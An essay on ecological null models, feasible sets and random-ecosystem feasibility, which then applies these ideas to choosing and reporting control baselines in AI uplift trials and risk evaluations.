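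### Testing the null models themselves

Ecologists needed a way to choose among the many possible null models. Gotelli compared nine, formed by combining three ways of treating species with three ways of treating islands. For species and for islands, a model could keep the real totals exactly, match them only on average, or ignore them and treat all species or all islands alike.

Gotelli also compared four statistics. One was the number of pairs that never meet. Another was the *C-score*, which gives credit for partial separation. For each pair of species, it multiplies the number of islands that have only the first by the number that have only the second, and then averages over all pairs:

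$$C = \text{average of } (S_i - Q)(S_k - Q)$$

where *Sᵢ* and *Sₖ* are the two species' numbers of islands and *Q* is the number they share. In Zhang's table, the pairs that meet once score 1 each and the pair that never meets scores 4, so the C-score is 2. The other two statistics were the number of different combinations of species found on the islands, and a ratio based on how much the number of species varies from island to island.

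To measure false positives, Gotelli used four recipes to create random tables with the same dimensions and totals as the finch data, making 100 tables with each recipe. None of the recipes included interactions between species, so a good test with a 5% cut-off at each end should report an unusual pattern in only about 10% of tables. The rates below are averages over the four recipes and the statistics.

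| | Islands treated alike | Island totals matched on average | Island totals kept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species treated alike | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| Species totals matched on average | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Species totals kept exactly | 6% | 14% | 6% |

Only the three null models that kept each species' exact number of islands did well, because rare species often fail to meet by chance. For example, four species might have 20 records between them on ten islands. If two species live on nine islands each and two live on one each, random placement leaves an average of 1.3 pairs that never share an island. If all four live on five islands each, the average is only 0.02. A null model that evens out the species' totals therefore produces too few separated pairs, which makes ordinary rarity look like avoidance.

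Critics said that fixed totals "smuggle in" competition. Gotelli conceded that they might be right, but replied that letting the totals vary produces false positives.

A test that never reported a pattern would have no false positives, so Gotelli also checked whether tests missed real patterns. Gotelli started with an artificial table of 20 species and 20 sites, in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never shared a site, and gradually scrambled it by swapping entries within each row. A good test should detect the pattern while it is mostly intact and stop reporting it once it is gone.

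The best combination was the C-score with both sets of totals fixed, which kept detecting the pattern until about half of the entries had been rearranged. The number of species pairs that never occur together often failed to detect the pattern after only a few entries had been rearranged. It is the statistic closest to Diamond's claim, but a single stray record stops a pair from counting.

With both totals fixed, the finches had an unremarkable number of perfect checkerboards (91 separated pairs). But their C-score was 3.79, against an expected 2.75 (P < 0.001), so they did tend to live apart.

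However, the scrambling test can't answer the objection about hidden competition. Swapping entries within a row never changes how many islands a species occupies, so the test measures how well a null model detects rearrangement but provides no information about rivals that have become rare.

Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, raise a more basic problem. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a properly built test produces false positives at a rate the researcher chooses, such as 5%. Gotelli's random tables mostly came from different procedures than the null models under test. Rejecting the null hypothesis for one of those tables was therefore often correct, because the table did differ from what the null model produces.

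Gotelli's method in effect tests null models on tables generated by other null models, so it favors those that resemble the generators. Three of the four recipes for generating tables kept each species' exact number of islands, as did the three null models that performed best. The fourth recipe scattered the records over the whole table, the same way one of the poorly performing null models does. That null model must have had roughly the right error rate on those tables, so its 49% average implies a rate of around 60% on the other three kinds. If Gotelli had used only the fourth recipe, that null model would have been among the best performers.

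A later benchmark by Werner Ulrich and Gotelli, from 2010, covered 84 combinations of null model and statistic, but Molina and Stone think it has the same flaw. A fair comparison would need data on what a community would look like if its species didn't interact. Ecologists almost never have such data, which is largely why they need null models.

This criticism is right about what the error rates mean, but the rates are still useful. They show that if species differ in how widespread they are for reasons other than competition, six of the nine null models will often lead ecologists to mistake those differences for interactions. Whether that condition holds for a particular set of birds can't be determined from the error rates.

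Molina and Stone recommend choosing a null model mainly on biological grounds. For example, whether to fix the number of species on each island depends on whether there is an ecological reason for some sites to support more species than others. Gotelli gave similar advice for different kinds of data, using the example of ants caught in 25 small traps set for 48 hours in a field in Virginia. Thirteen traps caught nothing, and 48 pairs of species never shared a trap. A null model that matched each trap's catch on average left the empty traps empty and crowded the ants into the other twelve. It predicted about 42 separated pairs, so 48 looked unusually high (P = 0.014). But the traps were identical and stood in the same field, so there was little reason to think ants could not have fallen into the empty ones. When Gotelli treated all the traps alike and kept each species' total, the prediction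 rose to about 50, and the species no longer seemed to avoid each other.

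## Comparing only with outcomes that could occur

The constraints in a null model determine which outcomes are possible. In Zhang's example of three species on four islands, only 15 tables had the required totals. A table with any other totals would have described a different archipelago.

Ecologists use the word "feasible" for two limits on which outcomes could occur. One is arithmetic. If a community has a given number of individuals and species, the abundances of its species must sum to the number of individuals. The other depends on a model of how populations grow. The model's equations can balance at a negative population, such as minus 16 birds, which can't occur in nature. Both limits give good reasons to exclude impossible outcomes, but neither determines how likely the remaining outcomes are.

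### Dividing individuals among species

A *species abundance distribution* lists how many individuals each species in a community has, without naming the species. In nearly every community, a few species are common and most are rare. Ecologists call this shape a hollow curve and have proposed many biological explanations for it. In 2013, Kenneth Locey and Ethan White examined how much of the shape follows from two numbers, the total number of individuals (*N*) and the number of species (*S*). The feasible set contains every distribution with those totals.

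Locey and McGlinn (2013) show in *Efficient algorithms for sampling feasible sets of macroecological patterns* that six individuals can be divided among three species in only three ways: 4-1-1, 3-2-1 and 2-2-2. 5-1-0 does not count because it has only two species.

To use this set as a baseline, an ecologist also has to decide how likely each of the three outcomes is. *Null expectations and null hypothesis testing for the species abundance distribution* (2021) distinguishes three approaches, which give different answers even with only three outcomes.

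| What is equally likely | 4-1-1 | 3-2-1 | 2-2-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distribution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each ordered division among named species | 3/10 | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| Each assignment of labelled individuals | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

The first row treats the three distributions alike. For the second, name the species a, b and c. There are three ways to choose which species has four individuals, six ways to arrange 3-2-1, and only one way to arrange 2-2-2, which makes ten ordered divisions. For the third, also number the individuals from 1 to 6. The number of ways to give each species two of them is

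$$\frac{6!}{2!\,2!\,2!} = 90$$

The same calculation gives 90 ways to produce 4-1-1 and 360 to produce 3-2-1. With the 90 ways to produce 2-2-2, the total is 540, so the probability of 2-2-2 is 90/540, or 1/6.

The choice matters far more in larger communities. Suppose that 100 individuals belong to two species, and the rarer species has ten or fewer. The probability of this is 20% if all distributions are equally likely, and about 20% if all ordered divisions are equally likely. But if all assignments of labelled individuals are equally likely, it is about 3 in 100 million billion, because nearly all assignments split the individuals almost evenly. A community that is unremarkable under the first two assumptions would therefore look like overwhelming evidence of some biological process under the third.

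Each set of weights fits a different account of how communities form. If a community starts with one individual of each species and each new individual is the offspring of a randomly chosen member, common species grow faster and all ordered divisions end up equally likely. If individuals instead join species at random, regardless of how common each species already is, all labelled assignments in which every species has at least one member are equally likely. It is harder to think of a natural process that makes all distributions equally likely. Treating them as equally likely favors one way of counting over the other two, even though the usual reason for doing so is that it favors no shape.

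*Invariance in ecological pattern* makes a related point about models that assume as much randomness as the constraints allow. Ecologists usually measure this randomness on the scale they use to record abundances, but they have no prior reason to expect the underlying process to be random on that scale.

### Sampling the feasible set

Locey and White treated all distributions as equally likely. Listing them all is impractical for most real communities, since 1,000 individuals can be divided among ten species in about 890 trillion ways. A few hundred random draws are enough to describe such a set, but the original method produced them very slowly. It drew from all the ways to divide 1,000 individuals among any number of species and discarded every draw that didn't have exactly ten. The chance of keeping a draw was about 4 in 100 million billion.

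Locey and McGlinn avoided the wasted draws with a trick from number theory. If you write a distribution as rows of dots, one row per species, and then count the dots in each column, the largest number in the original becomes the number of species in the new distribution. For example, the three ways to divide six individuals so that the largest species has three are 3-3, 3-2-1 and 3-1-1-1. Counting by column gives 2-2-2, 3-2-1 and 4-1-1, which is the feasible set for three species. A computer can therefore fix the largest number at *S*, draw the rest at random, and swap the rows and columns. Locey and White had needed more than 10,000 computer hours to analyze 9,562 of their 15,950 distributions, while the new method analyzed 14,786 in under 1,000 hours.

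### How real communities depart from the baseline

Most distributions in a large feasible set are hollow curves. A community would probably have a hollow curve anyway, so finding one is weak evidence for any particular biological explanation. But Locey and White also found that real communities were often more uneven than most of the distributions in their feasible set.

*Empirical abundance distributions are more uneven than expected given their statistical baseline* (Diaz et al., 2021) tested this on about 22,000 communities and found that real ones were highly uneven and dominated by rare species compared with their baselines. *Proportions of extreme values the usual direction* (Diaz, 2021), a draft table released with the project's code, gives results for each dataset. The percentages below are the shares of communities that were extreme relative to random draws from their own feasible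 sets. If real communities were also random draws, about 5% would have an unusual shape, and about 2.5% would be extreme on each of the other two measures.

| Dataset | Communities | Unusual shape | Unusually uneven | Unusually many rare species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding birds, North America | 2,773 | 23% | 21% | 4.5% |
| Forest inventory plots, United States | 18,447 | 7.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
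| Gentry's forest transects | 224 | 34% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Mammals | 552 | 32% | 28% | 13% |
| Miscellaneous | 494 | 59% | 53% | 27% |

Every dataset had more unusually uneven communities than expected by chance. In the four datasets other than the forest inventory, about 25% of communities were unusually uneven, ten times the expected share. The forest inventory had only about twice the expected share, but it supplied more than four-fifths of the communities, so the share across all five datasets was about 9%. This is strong evidence that real communities are not random draws from their feasible sets, but it doesn't mean a typical community is far from its baseline.

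The evidence for an excess of rare species is less consistent, since two of the five datasets had fewer extreme communities than expected by chance. Some communities in Gentry's transects are instead unusually even, and most of these have fewer than three individuals per species.

The choice of weights probably doesn't explain the unevenness. Treating labelled assignments as equally likely would make even communities more typical, so real communities would look more unusual. Diaz and colleagues suggest that the departures may reflect biological processes acting in addition to the mathematical constraints. The Narcissus effect may also apply here, since biology may have affected *N* and *S* themselves.

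### Why small communities say little

With six individuals and three species, no result can be statistically significant if all distributions are equally likely. Even the most uneven outcome, 4-1-1, has a probability of one third. A significant result at the 2.5% level requires at least 40 possible distributions, and three species have that many only with 22 or more individuals.

Even then, only the most uneven distribution, 20-1-1, would count as extreme. A community split 18-2-2 would not count as extreme, although one species makes up 82% of it, because it is the fourth most uneven of the 40 distributions and so has a P value of 4/40, or 10%.

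Counting more individuals doesn't fix this. When individuals greatly outnumber species, the probability that the commonest species has at least a share *x* of them is approximately

$$P(\text{largest share} \geq x) \approx S(1-x)^{S-1}$$

for any *x* of one half or more. With three species and a share of 82%, this is still about 10%, however many individuals there are. With five species it is about 0.5%. A large community with many species has so many possible distributions that most of them look alike, and an unusual one is easier to recognize.

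This probably explains the forest inventory's weak results, since many of its plots have few species and few trees. The same project matched 371 of the plots with communities from other datasets that had the same numbers of species and individuals, and the two groups were extreme equally often. The forest plots may therefore be just as uneven for their size as other communities, and the low percentages in the table are poor evidence that forests follow different rules.

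### Equilibria with negative populations

The other technical use of "feasible" comes from a dispute over whether ecosystems with many species are stable. In 1972, Robert May studied random ecosystems, in which a model assigns the effects of species on one another by chance. Let *S* be the number of species, *C* the share of possible links between species that exist, *σ* the typical strength of an interaction, and |*θ*| the strength with which each species limits its own growth. A large random ecosystem tends to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

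$$\sigma\sqrt{CS} < |\theta|$$

If *C* is 0.25, *σ* is 0.4 and |*θ*| is 1, this holds only for fewer than 25 species. May's result contradicted the common view that complexity makes ecosystems more stable.

May had assumed that each random ecosystem had an equilibrium with positive populations. Roberts pointed out in 1974 that it might not. Suppose that two bird species would have populations of 100 and 50 if each lived alone, and that every bird of one species takes up the room of 0.6 birds of the other. Both populations are constant when

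$$x_1 = 100 - 0.6x_2, \qquad x_2 = 50 - 0.6x_1$$

The solution is about 109 birds of the first species and −16 of the second, so the two can't coexist. The second species would die out and the first would settle at 100. A stability test based only on the interactions would still pass this pair, because each species limits itself more than it limits the other. If competition were weaker, with 0.4 in place of 0.6, the solution would be about 95 and 12, which is feasible.

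Roberts therefore wanted ecologists to compare stability only among ecosystems with feasible equilibria. According to Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues (2018), in *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems*, Roberts's simulations of such ecosystems found that stability *increased* with the number of species. Gilpin (1975), in *Stability of feasible predator-prey systems*, credited Roberts with adding a new dimension to the analysis and applied the requirement to predators and their prey. (This is Michael Gilpin, who later joined Diamond in criticizing the null models of island birds.)

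Roberts's result is about feasible ecosystems, so it doesn't show that random ecosystems with many species are usually stable. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 random ecosystems with five species are feasible, and 300 of those are stable. Of 1,000 with 20 species, only ten are feasible, but all ten are stable. The share of feasible ecosystems that are stable rises from 75% to 100%, while the share of all ecosystems that are both feasible and stable falls from 30% to 1%. The first share matters for questions about ecosystems that exist, and the second for questions about how easily they could arise by chance.

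Roberts did not examine how the chance of feasibility changes with the number of species. Dougoud and colleagues did. They let interactions get weaker as each species gained more links, dividing their strength by √(*CS*). May's condition then becomes *σ* < |*θ*|, which a community of any size can meet. But each species' equilibrium population still varies randomly around a positive average, so it has some chance of being negative, and one negative population makes the whole equilibrium infeasible. In a large ecosystem, the probability that all *S* populations are positive is about

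$$P_S \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\theta^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}}\right)^{S}$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Because Φ is always less than 1, raising it to the power *S* eventually brings the result close to zero. The table applies the formula with |*θ*| equal to 1. Every case in it meets May's condition.

| *σ* | 50 species | 100 species | 500 species |
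|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 93% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 0.007% | Practically zero |

These figures are best cases, because the formula uses the growth rates most favorable to feasibility. Ecosystems of 500 species can therefore satisfy May's condition even when almost none of them have an equilibrium at which all their species survive.

Real ecosystems with hundreds of species exist, so most of these random ecosystems are a poor comparison for them. One explanation is that real interactions are weaker. Dougoud and colleagues found that ecosystems of any size can have feasible equilibria if interactions weaken fast enough as species are added and growth rates are suitable. But in networks without realistic structure, the most favorable growth rates then lead all species to the same abundance, unlike in a hollow curve. Abundances still varied in models built to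 resemble real food webs.

Feasibility in this sense is only as reliable as the model behind it. No theory allows six individuals to be split 5-1-0 among three species, but whether an equilibrium has negative populations depends on how the model represents eating, growth and competition. Most of these results assume that a predator's intake keeps rising in proportion to its prey. When Dougoud and colleagues let predators become full in one type of network, that network behaved like one with weak interactions. An ecologist using an inaccurate model may therefore exclude an outcome as infeasible even though it happens in nature.

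### Testing for a cause and measuring its strength

Even a comparison with only possible outcomes can mislead if ecologists use it to answer the wrong question. In *Modeling* (Bausman, 2018), the philosopher William Bausman distinguishes two uses of the models behind such comparisons. *Null modeling* tests whether a process helps cause a type of pattern. *Baseline modeling* measures how much each of several processes contributed to a particular instance of a pattern, when scientists already accept that all of them play a part.

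An early example of null modeling concerned the number of species per genus. Ecologists had suggested that competition between species of the same genus affects this ratio. Suppose that a mainland has 50 genera with two species each, and ten of the 100 species reach an island at random. The expected number of genera on the island is

$$50\left(1 - \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99}\right) \approx 9.5$$

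The ratio falls from 2 on the mainland to about 1.05 on the island even without competition. Ecologists found that random draws gave ratios similar to the real ones. This undermined the ratio as evidence of competition but did not show that competition was absent.

Bausman's example of baseline modeling comes from physics. A body moves in a straight line at constant speed when no force acts on it, so physicists can use a planet's departure from that path to measure gravity. This works because they have good independent reasons to trust the baseline. In null modeling, by contrast, scientists don't have to believe that the null model is true.

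Ecologists make a mistake when they run a null test and draw a baseline conclusion from it. Bausman's main example is Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory of ecology, which treats all individuals as equivalent whatever their species. Some of the theory's users argued that because the neutral model fit a pattern well enough, history and chance must be the dominant causes of that pattern. But a good fit shows only that competition isn't needed to produce the pattern. To conclude that history and chance dominate, they would also need evidence that the neutral model correctly describes what happens without competition.

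The same caution applies to feasible sets, because counting distributions does not model births and deaths, and nobody has observed a community without ecological processes to check whether it would resemble a random draw. The results of Diaz and colleagues are therefore good evidence that something makes communities more uneven than random draws from the feasible set. They would measure the strength of ecological processes only if a community without those processes resembled a random draw.

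A correct baseline would still show only the net effect. If one process makes a community much more uneven and another makes it more even by the same amount, the community matches its baseline although both processes are strong.

### Chance as the default explanation

In 1979, Donald Strong, Simberloff and a colleague argued that randomness should have "logical primacy", so ecologists would have to test other hypotheses against it. Leigh Van Valen complained in 1985 that biologists had started to treat such null hypotheses as true until someone disproved them. Others objected that a standard statistical test requires hypotheses that exclude each other, whereas chance and competition can both shape the same archipelago.

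Zhang also argues against privileging chance in this way. The practice is justified by analogy with controlled experiments, where the null hypothesis predicts what should happen if the treatment has no effect. An ecologist's shuffled data are only a substitute for a control group, and how good a substitute depends on the constraints the ecologist chose. R. A. Fisher, who popularized the null hypothesis, thought that an experiment could disprove a null hypothesis but never prove it.

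A calculation shows how little a failed test may prove. Suppose that an ecologist thinks there is a 50% chance that competition separates two species. The test would detect competition 40% of the time if it were present, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time if it were not. After a result that isn't significant, the probability of competition is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 39\%$$

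The test should make the ecologist somewhat more doubtful. It gives no reason to accept chance as the explanation.

"Chance" can also mean several different hypotheses, as the three sets of weights for six individuals show. To accept chance by default, an ecologist would first have to choose one of them, and the data don't determine which.

Zhang nevertheless thinks null models are useful for challenging commonsense judgments about how a strange pattern came about, and compares them with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people who only mildly prefer neighbors like themselves can end up in sharply divided neighborhoods. A divided city is therefore weaker evidence of strong prejudice than it appears, though the model doesn't prove that real segregation has mild causes.

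Null models do the same for hasty explanations in ecology. Suppose a theory of competition predicts a hollow curve with 95% probability, and the feasible set produces one 90% of the time. Observing a hollow curve then multiplies the odds in favor of competition by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Strong and Simberloff were right that a good fit means little if the pattern was likely anyway, and ecologists often can't tell how likely it was until they calculate it. But they went too far in holding that an explanation gets no support from the data until ecologists have rejected the null.

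Researchers can use a null model this way without believing it or testing it first. Zhang denies that biologists have to test a null model before pursuing their own hypotheses, which is reasonable because other evidence can be more direct. If ecologists remove one species from several islands and its rival soon spreads there, but not on similar islands where they removed nothing, they have good evidence of competition whatever the shuffled tables show.

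## Choosing and reporting a feasible baseline

Nobody appears to have applied ecologists' null models to AI uplift. Among the closest work, *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses population ecology to model when a group of collaborating AI agents becomes large enough to gain members faster than it loses them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes a "null model", but it is a statistical fit to a simulation's starting conditions and doesn't shuffle data under constraints, as ecologists' null models do. Any lesson AI evaluators draw from studies of island birds is therefore an inference, and some of the parallels are much better than others.

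The biggest difference between the fields is that researchers observe the control group in a randomized trial but simulate one in a null model. People in a control group do whatever they would do without the AI model, and the researchers count how many succeed, so they need no theory of how people search the web. Connor and Simberloff had to decide which features of an archipelago would stay the same without competition, and their critics mostly attacked that decision. Evaluators who can run a control group can avoid much of this dispute.

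### Which parallels hold

A control group that uses AI-assisted search resembles a null model whose fixed totals already reflect competition (the Narcissus effect), because both baselines already include part of the effect being measured. In the invented example from the first section, people succeed 20% of the time on a restricted internet, 40% with AI-assisted search and 60% with the new model. A trial whose control group has AI-assisted search would miss 20 of the 40 percentage points that the new model adds over a restricted internet. Evaluators can measure the missing part by adding a group with the restricted internet, but ecologists can't add an archipelago without competition.

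The parallel is closer for effects of AI that no firewall can remove, such as AI-written web pages, or skills that people have learned from chatbots or lost by relying on them. Every control group recruited today is subject to these effects, so adding another group would not show how much they matter.

If ecologists choose the wrong source pool for an island, their expected number of species is wrong, and so is any conclusion about what is missing. Choosing the wrong recruits for a randomized trial is less damaging because both groups come from the same recruits, so the comparison stays fair, but the result may describe the wrong people. Suppose that one recruit in five resembles the people a decision is about, and that AI raises this recruit's chance of success by 40 percentage points but has no effect on the others. The average uplift in the trial would be 8 points. Diamond and Gilpin criticized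 null models for the same dilution, because the models mixed a few competitors with many unrelated birds.

The choice of recruits matters more when the two groups come from different studies. If a team in 2028 compares its novices with Active Site's control group from 2025, and its own recruits include more biology students, some of the apparent progress will be due to the students. As a precaution, Graves and Gotelli chose species using evidence from outside the island. Evaluators should likewise decide who counts as relevant using outside evidence, such as records of past plots, rather than how well people did in the trial.

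A rough counterpart to a feasible set is the list of toolkits that a particular attacker could really have. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, narrowed down cyberattack scenarios in a similar way. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave them 560 possibilities. They removed implausible ones (amateur hackers rarely attack well-guarded defense targets) and favored those common in past incidents. They kept some novel elements because past incidents can't include attacks that only AI makes possible. A list of toolkits is much less certain than a feasible set that follows from arithmetic, because it depends on expert judgment and may leave something out.

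A list of toolkits also doesn't show how common each one is, just as a list of the ways to divide six individuals doesn't show how likely each division is. Suppose that attackers without the new model would use either AI-assisted search or the previous model. If half would use each, their average success rate is 47.5% and the new model adds 12.5 points. If nine in ten would use the previous model, the average is 53.5% and the new model adds 6.5 points. A rule that required extra safeguards above 10 points would apply in the first case but not the second. Treating the toolkits as equally common is also an assumption, and evaluators should defend it or use a different one.

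The parallel is weakest between multiple null models and multiple baselines. Connor and Simberloff's null model kept the totals for each island and species exactly, while Gilpin and Diamond's 1982 model matched them only on average, as the review *Nestedness in complex networks* (2019) explains. Both pairs wanted to know what the same archipelago would look like without competition, so if their null models produced different results, at least one was wrong. Uplifts of 5, 20 and 40 points can all be right if they are measured against different baselines, because each baseline is used for a different question.

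Still, ecologists' advice on how to choose applies to both. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (2023), a review of null models for ecological networks, says that researchers often use these models fairly blindly and should settle their question before choosing constraints. In one example, two sets of constraints lead to contrasting conclusions about the same data.

### When nobody can run a control group

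Ecology is most useful when a baseline can't be run as a control group or found in a record. A government might want to know how today's novices would do if modern AI had never existed. In the invented example, 20% of novices succeed on a restricted internet today, and a record shows that 15% of similar people succeeded in 2023. An analyst has to decide what would have been the same without AI.

| Assumption | Success without AI | Rise with the new model |
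|---|---|---|
| AI has not changed the restricted internet or people's skills | 20% | 40 points |
| AI-written pages caused the whole improvement since 2023 | 15% | 45 points |
| Reliance on chatbots has cost people 10 points' worth of research skill | 30% | 30 points |

Neither the trial nor the record shows which assumption is right. The analyst should therefore publish the range, from 30 to 45 points, and the assumptions behind it, because a single number would look like a measurement even though it came from a model.

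The assumed world should also resemble the real one in everything except AI. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024), which discusses null models of the brain, warns that null systems very different from the real one can prevent researchers from characterizing their subject properly. For example, comparing a hacker who has AI with a person who has no computer would show a large difference, but most of it would be due to the computer.

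Bausman's warning in *Modeling* applies here as well: measuring how much AI contributed requires independent evidence that the assumed world is right.

Wildlife management offers a precedent for using null models in practical decisions. Managers who set mallard hunting limits compare several models of the duck population and adjust each model's weight as results come in. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* points out that one model can gain weight even when all of them are inadequate, and proposes adding an ecological null model as a benchmark. An AI developer that compares its model only with other AI models has the same problem, because a ranking doesn't show whether all the ranked models are dangerous.

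### A procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons with existing advice on trials.

1. Name the decision, the people whose behavior it is about, and the date.
2. List the toolkits those people could have on that date, including any AI.
3. Discard toolkits that those people couldn't be limited to, and toolkits that the evaluator can neither create nor look up.
4. From the rest, choose as the control condition the one that differs from the treatment only in the AI under study.
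5. Add a fixed reference, such as a recorded result from an earlier year, to show the trend.
6. Report the success rates and the difference for each comparison.

Most of this procedure has support in the evaluation literature. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues advised matching the comparison to the decision, and Murray and colleagues start from a specific attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues want people without AI to have the tools typically available to them, so that the study doesn't artificially lower their performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires conditions that are identical except for AI access. The explicit feasibility check and the practice of publishing what an assumed baseline holds fixed are inferences from ecology. Nobody has tested whether the whole procedure leads to better decisions.

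Evaluators should record the baselines they rule out as infeasible. A trial may be unable to reproduce a hostile group's private expertise, but the group still exists, so the report should list it as untested. Otherwise, readers may assume that the trial covers it.

Researchers can easily choose the wrong control condition even when they fully control the experimental setting. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study whose control group could use Google with its AI features turned off. The researchers accepted that this differs from what students normally experience, which is reasonable if they want to separate ordinary search from conversational AI. However, the AI group had ChatGPT and no search engine, so the study measured the effect of replacing search with ChatGPT. Letting both groups use Google would have isolated the effect of adding ChatGPT.

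The fixed reference serves a different purpose from the control condition, so it doesn't have to reflect the options people have today. A result recorded in 2023 can be the fixed reference, even though the tools of 2023 would be a poor control condition for a trial in 2026.

### Releasing one model

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model this month, and the previous model will stay available either way. The people of concern are novices who can use any product on the market. Their possible toolkits are the restricted internet, AI-assisted search and the previous model.

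The restricted internet drops out because nothing limits these people to it. Someone might avoid chatbots for fear that the company would report them, but that person would probably avoid the new model too, so releasing it would add nothing for them. (This is less clear if the company plans to publish the new model's weights. A person who avoids online chatbots might be willing to run a model on their own computer, and the right comparison would then be the best open-weight model already available.)

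AI-assisted search and the previous model are both feasible. If the treatment group has ordinary web access, the previous model and the new model, the control group should have everything except the new model. The control group's success rate is then 55%, and the uplift is 5 percentage points.

This is also by far the most expensive comparison to run. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the sample sizes are:

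| Control condition | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted internet | 40 points | about 20 |
| AI-assisted search | 20 points | about 95 |
| Previous model | 5 points | about 1,530 |

A trial with 100 people per group would estimate a 5-point uplift with a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could not show whether the uplift was above or below a 10-point limit. A baseline can be easy to create but still impractical because recruiting enough participants costs too much.

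Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that European law requires regulators' demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation must therefore provide useful information about the risk, be no more burdensome than any equally informative alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest starting with less demanding tests that can rule out elevated risk and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

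The company in the example could sensibly start by running both models on several difficult benchmarks. If the new model does no better, a trial with 3,000 people is hard to justify. If it does much better, the true uplift may well be larger than 5 points, and a larger uplift takes fewer people to detect. If it does only moderately better, the company should say that it doesn't know whether the uplift exceeds the limit.

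The answer also depends on the date. If the company plans to withdraw the previous model next month regardless, and no rival offers anything similar, people would soon be left with AI-assisted search. The relevant uplift would then be 20 points.

### Judging total risk since 2023

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how much more dangerous novices have become since 2023. It cares about what they can do with everything now available, whoever made it. Their success rate today is 60%. If a comparable group achieved 15% in 2023, that result is a feasible baseline and the rise is 45 percentage points.

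The previous model had already raised the rate to 55%, so 40 of the 45 percentage points came before the new release. Blocking the release would prevent only the last 5. The ministry therefore needs to prepare for a large increase in risk even if the company's decision to release the model is defensible.

If nobody recorded a result in 2023, the ministry could have a control group use today's restricted internet, and would then measure a rise of 40 points. It should describe this as an estimate, because the control group's score would already include 5 points of improvement since 2023.

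Success rates are also only part of total risk. Murray and colleagues estimate risk from the number of actors, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They first estimate each quantity with little or no use of AI, relying heavily on historical frequencies, and then estimate how AI changes it. Suppose that ten people made one attempt each in 2023. At a 15% success rate, we would expect 1.5 successes. At a 60% success rate today, ten attempts would produce six. If easier access to AI also led twice as many people to try, there would be 12 successes, eight times as many as in 2023. A trial can't measure that increase in attempts because the researchers decide how many people take part.

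The two decisions compare as follows.

| | Releasing one model | Judging risk since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | The previous model, 55% | The recorded result from 2023, 15% |
| Rise to 60% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Other figures to report | 45 points since 2023, and 20 points over AI-assisted search | 5 points from the latest release |

### What existing proposals require

Current reporting makes such comparisons difficult. Gupta and colleagues compiled a table of earlier uplift studies with columns for the sample size, design, statistical methods, models and main finding, but none for what the control group could use. Three proposals would improve reporting, though each omits something.

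The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that researchers describe the technology or way of working that the AI replaces and, where feasible, use standard bundles of baselines and control conditions for common settings such as academic research or professional services. Shared bundles would make trials much easier to compare. But the practitioners didn't specify what the bundles should contain or who should update them, and unannounced changes to a bundle would let large gains in capability go unnoticed, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. Dating each bundle, and rerunning an old one alongside its replacement, would largely prevent this.

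STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives reports zero, half a point or a full point on each of 28 criteria. These criteria apply to chemical and biological benchmarks, but not to uplift trials. For benchmarks, STREAM warns that comparing models only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect that hides a worrying absolute level of capability. An appendix with provisional advice on uplift trials recommends disclosing which AI models the treatment group had and how researchers dealt with contamination, but doesn't specifically recommend listing what the control group could use.

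Under STREAM, developers should also report what results would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must state whether they registered this interpretation in advance, though apparently they need not have done so. The standard's example of a good answer includes the condition "Novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points" without specifying the baseline. In the invented example, the new model would meet this condition against a restricted internet but not against AI-assisted search.

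*Principles and Guidelines* has the strictest requirements for control groups of the three. It requires researchers to specify and justify the control condition, name it in the title, and register the protocol before the trial starts. It lists four options for the control: no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool, or standard practice. It gives no rule for choosing among them and doesn't address whether the relevant people could be in the chosen condition. It also doesn't require a fixed reference for comparisons across years. Its long list of robustness checks covers outliers, missing data and different statistical models, but not a different comparison group.

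One of the guidelines recommends giving the control group the same interface as the AI group with the AI features disabled, which can conflict with feasibility. This isolates the effect of the AI well, but nobody uses a chatbot with its AI disabled. For a decision about real attackers, an ordinary search engine would be a better control, even though the two groups would then see different interfaces.

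### Picking the convenient baseline

Evaluators who are free to choose among baselines may pick the one that suits them. In ecology, Molina and Stone note how much freedom researchers have in choosing a null model and a statistic, and *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* warns that someone could exploit the contrasting results these choices produce. By using different baselines, an AI company could truthfully tell customers that its model adds 40 points and tell regulators that it adds 5.

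Requiring everyone to use a single baseline wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to choose it and it would be wrong for many decisions. If every trial used the restricted internet as its baseline, a trivial upgrade would look as dangerous as the first chatbot. A long series of small upgrades would never look dangerous if each model were compared only with the previous one.

Preregistering one comparison helps with part of the problem, because it keeps a company from picking the lowest result afterward. Suppose three comparisons share the same AI group, and each has a true uplift of 10 points and a standard error of 6 points. A company that reports the lowest of the three estimates will report about 6.4 points on average, whereas a comparison chosen in advance would average 10.

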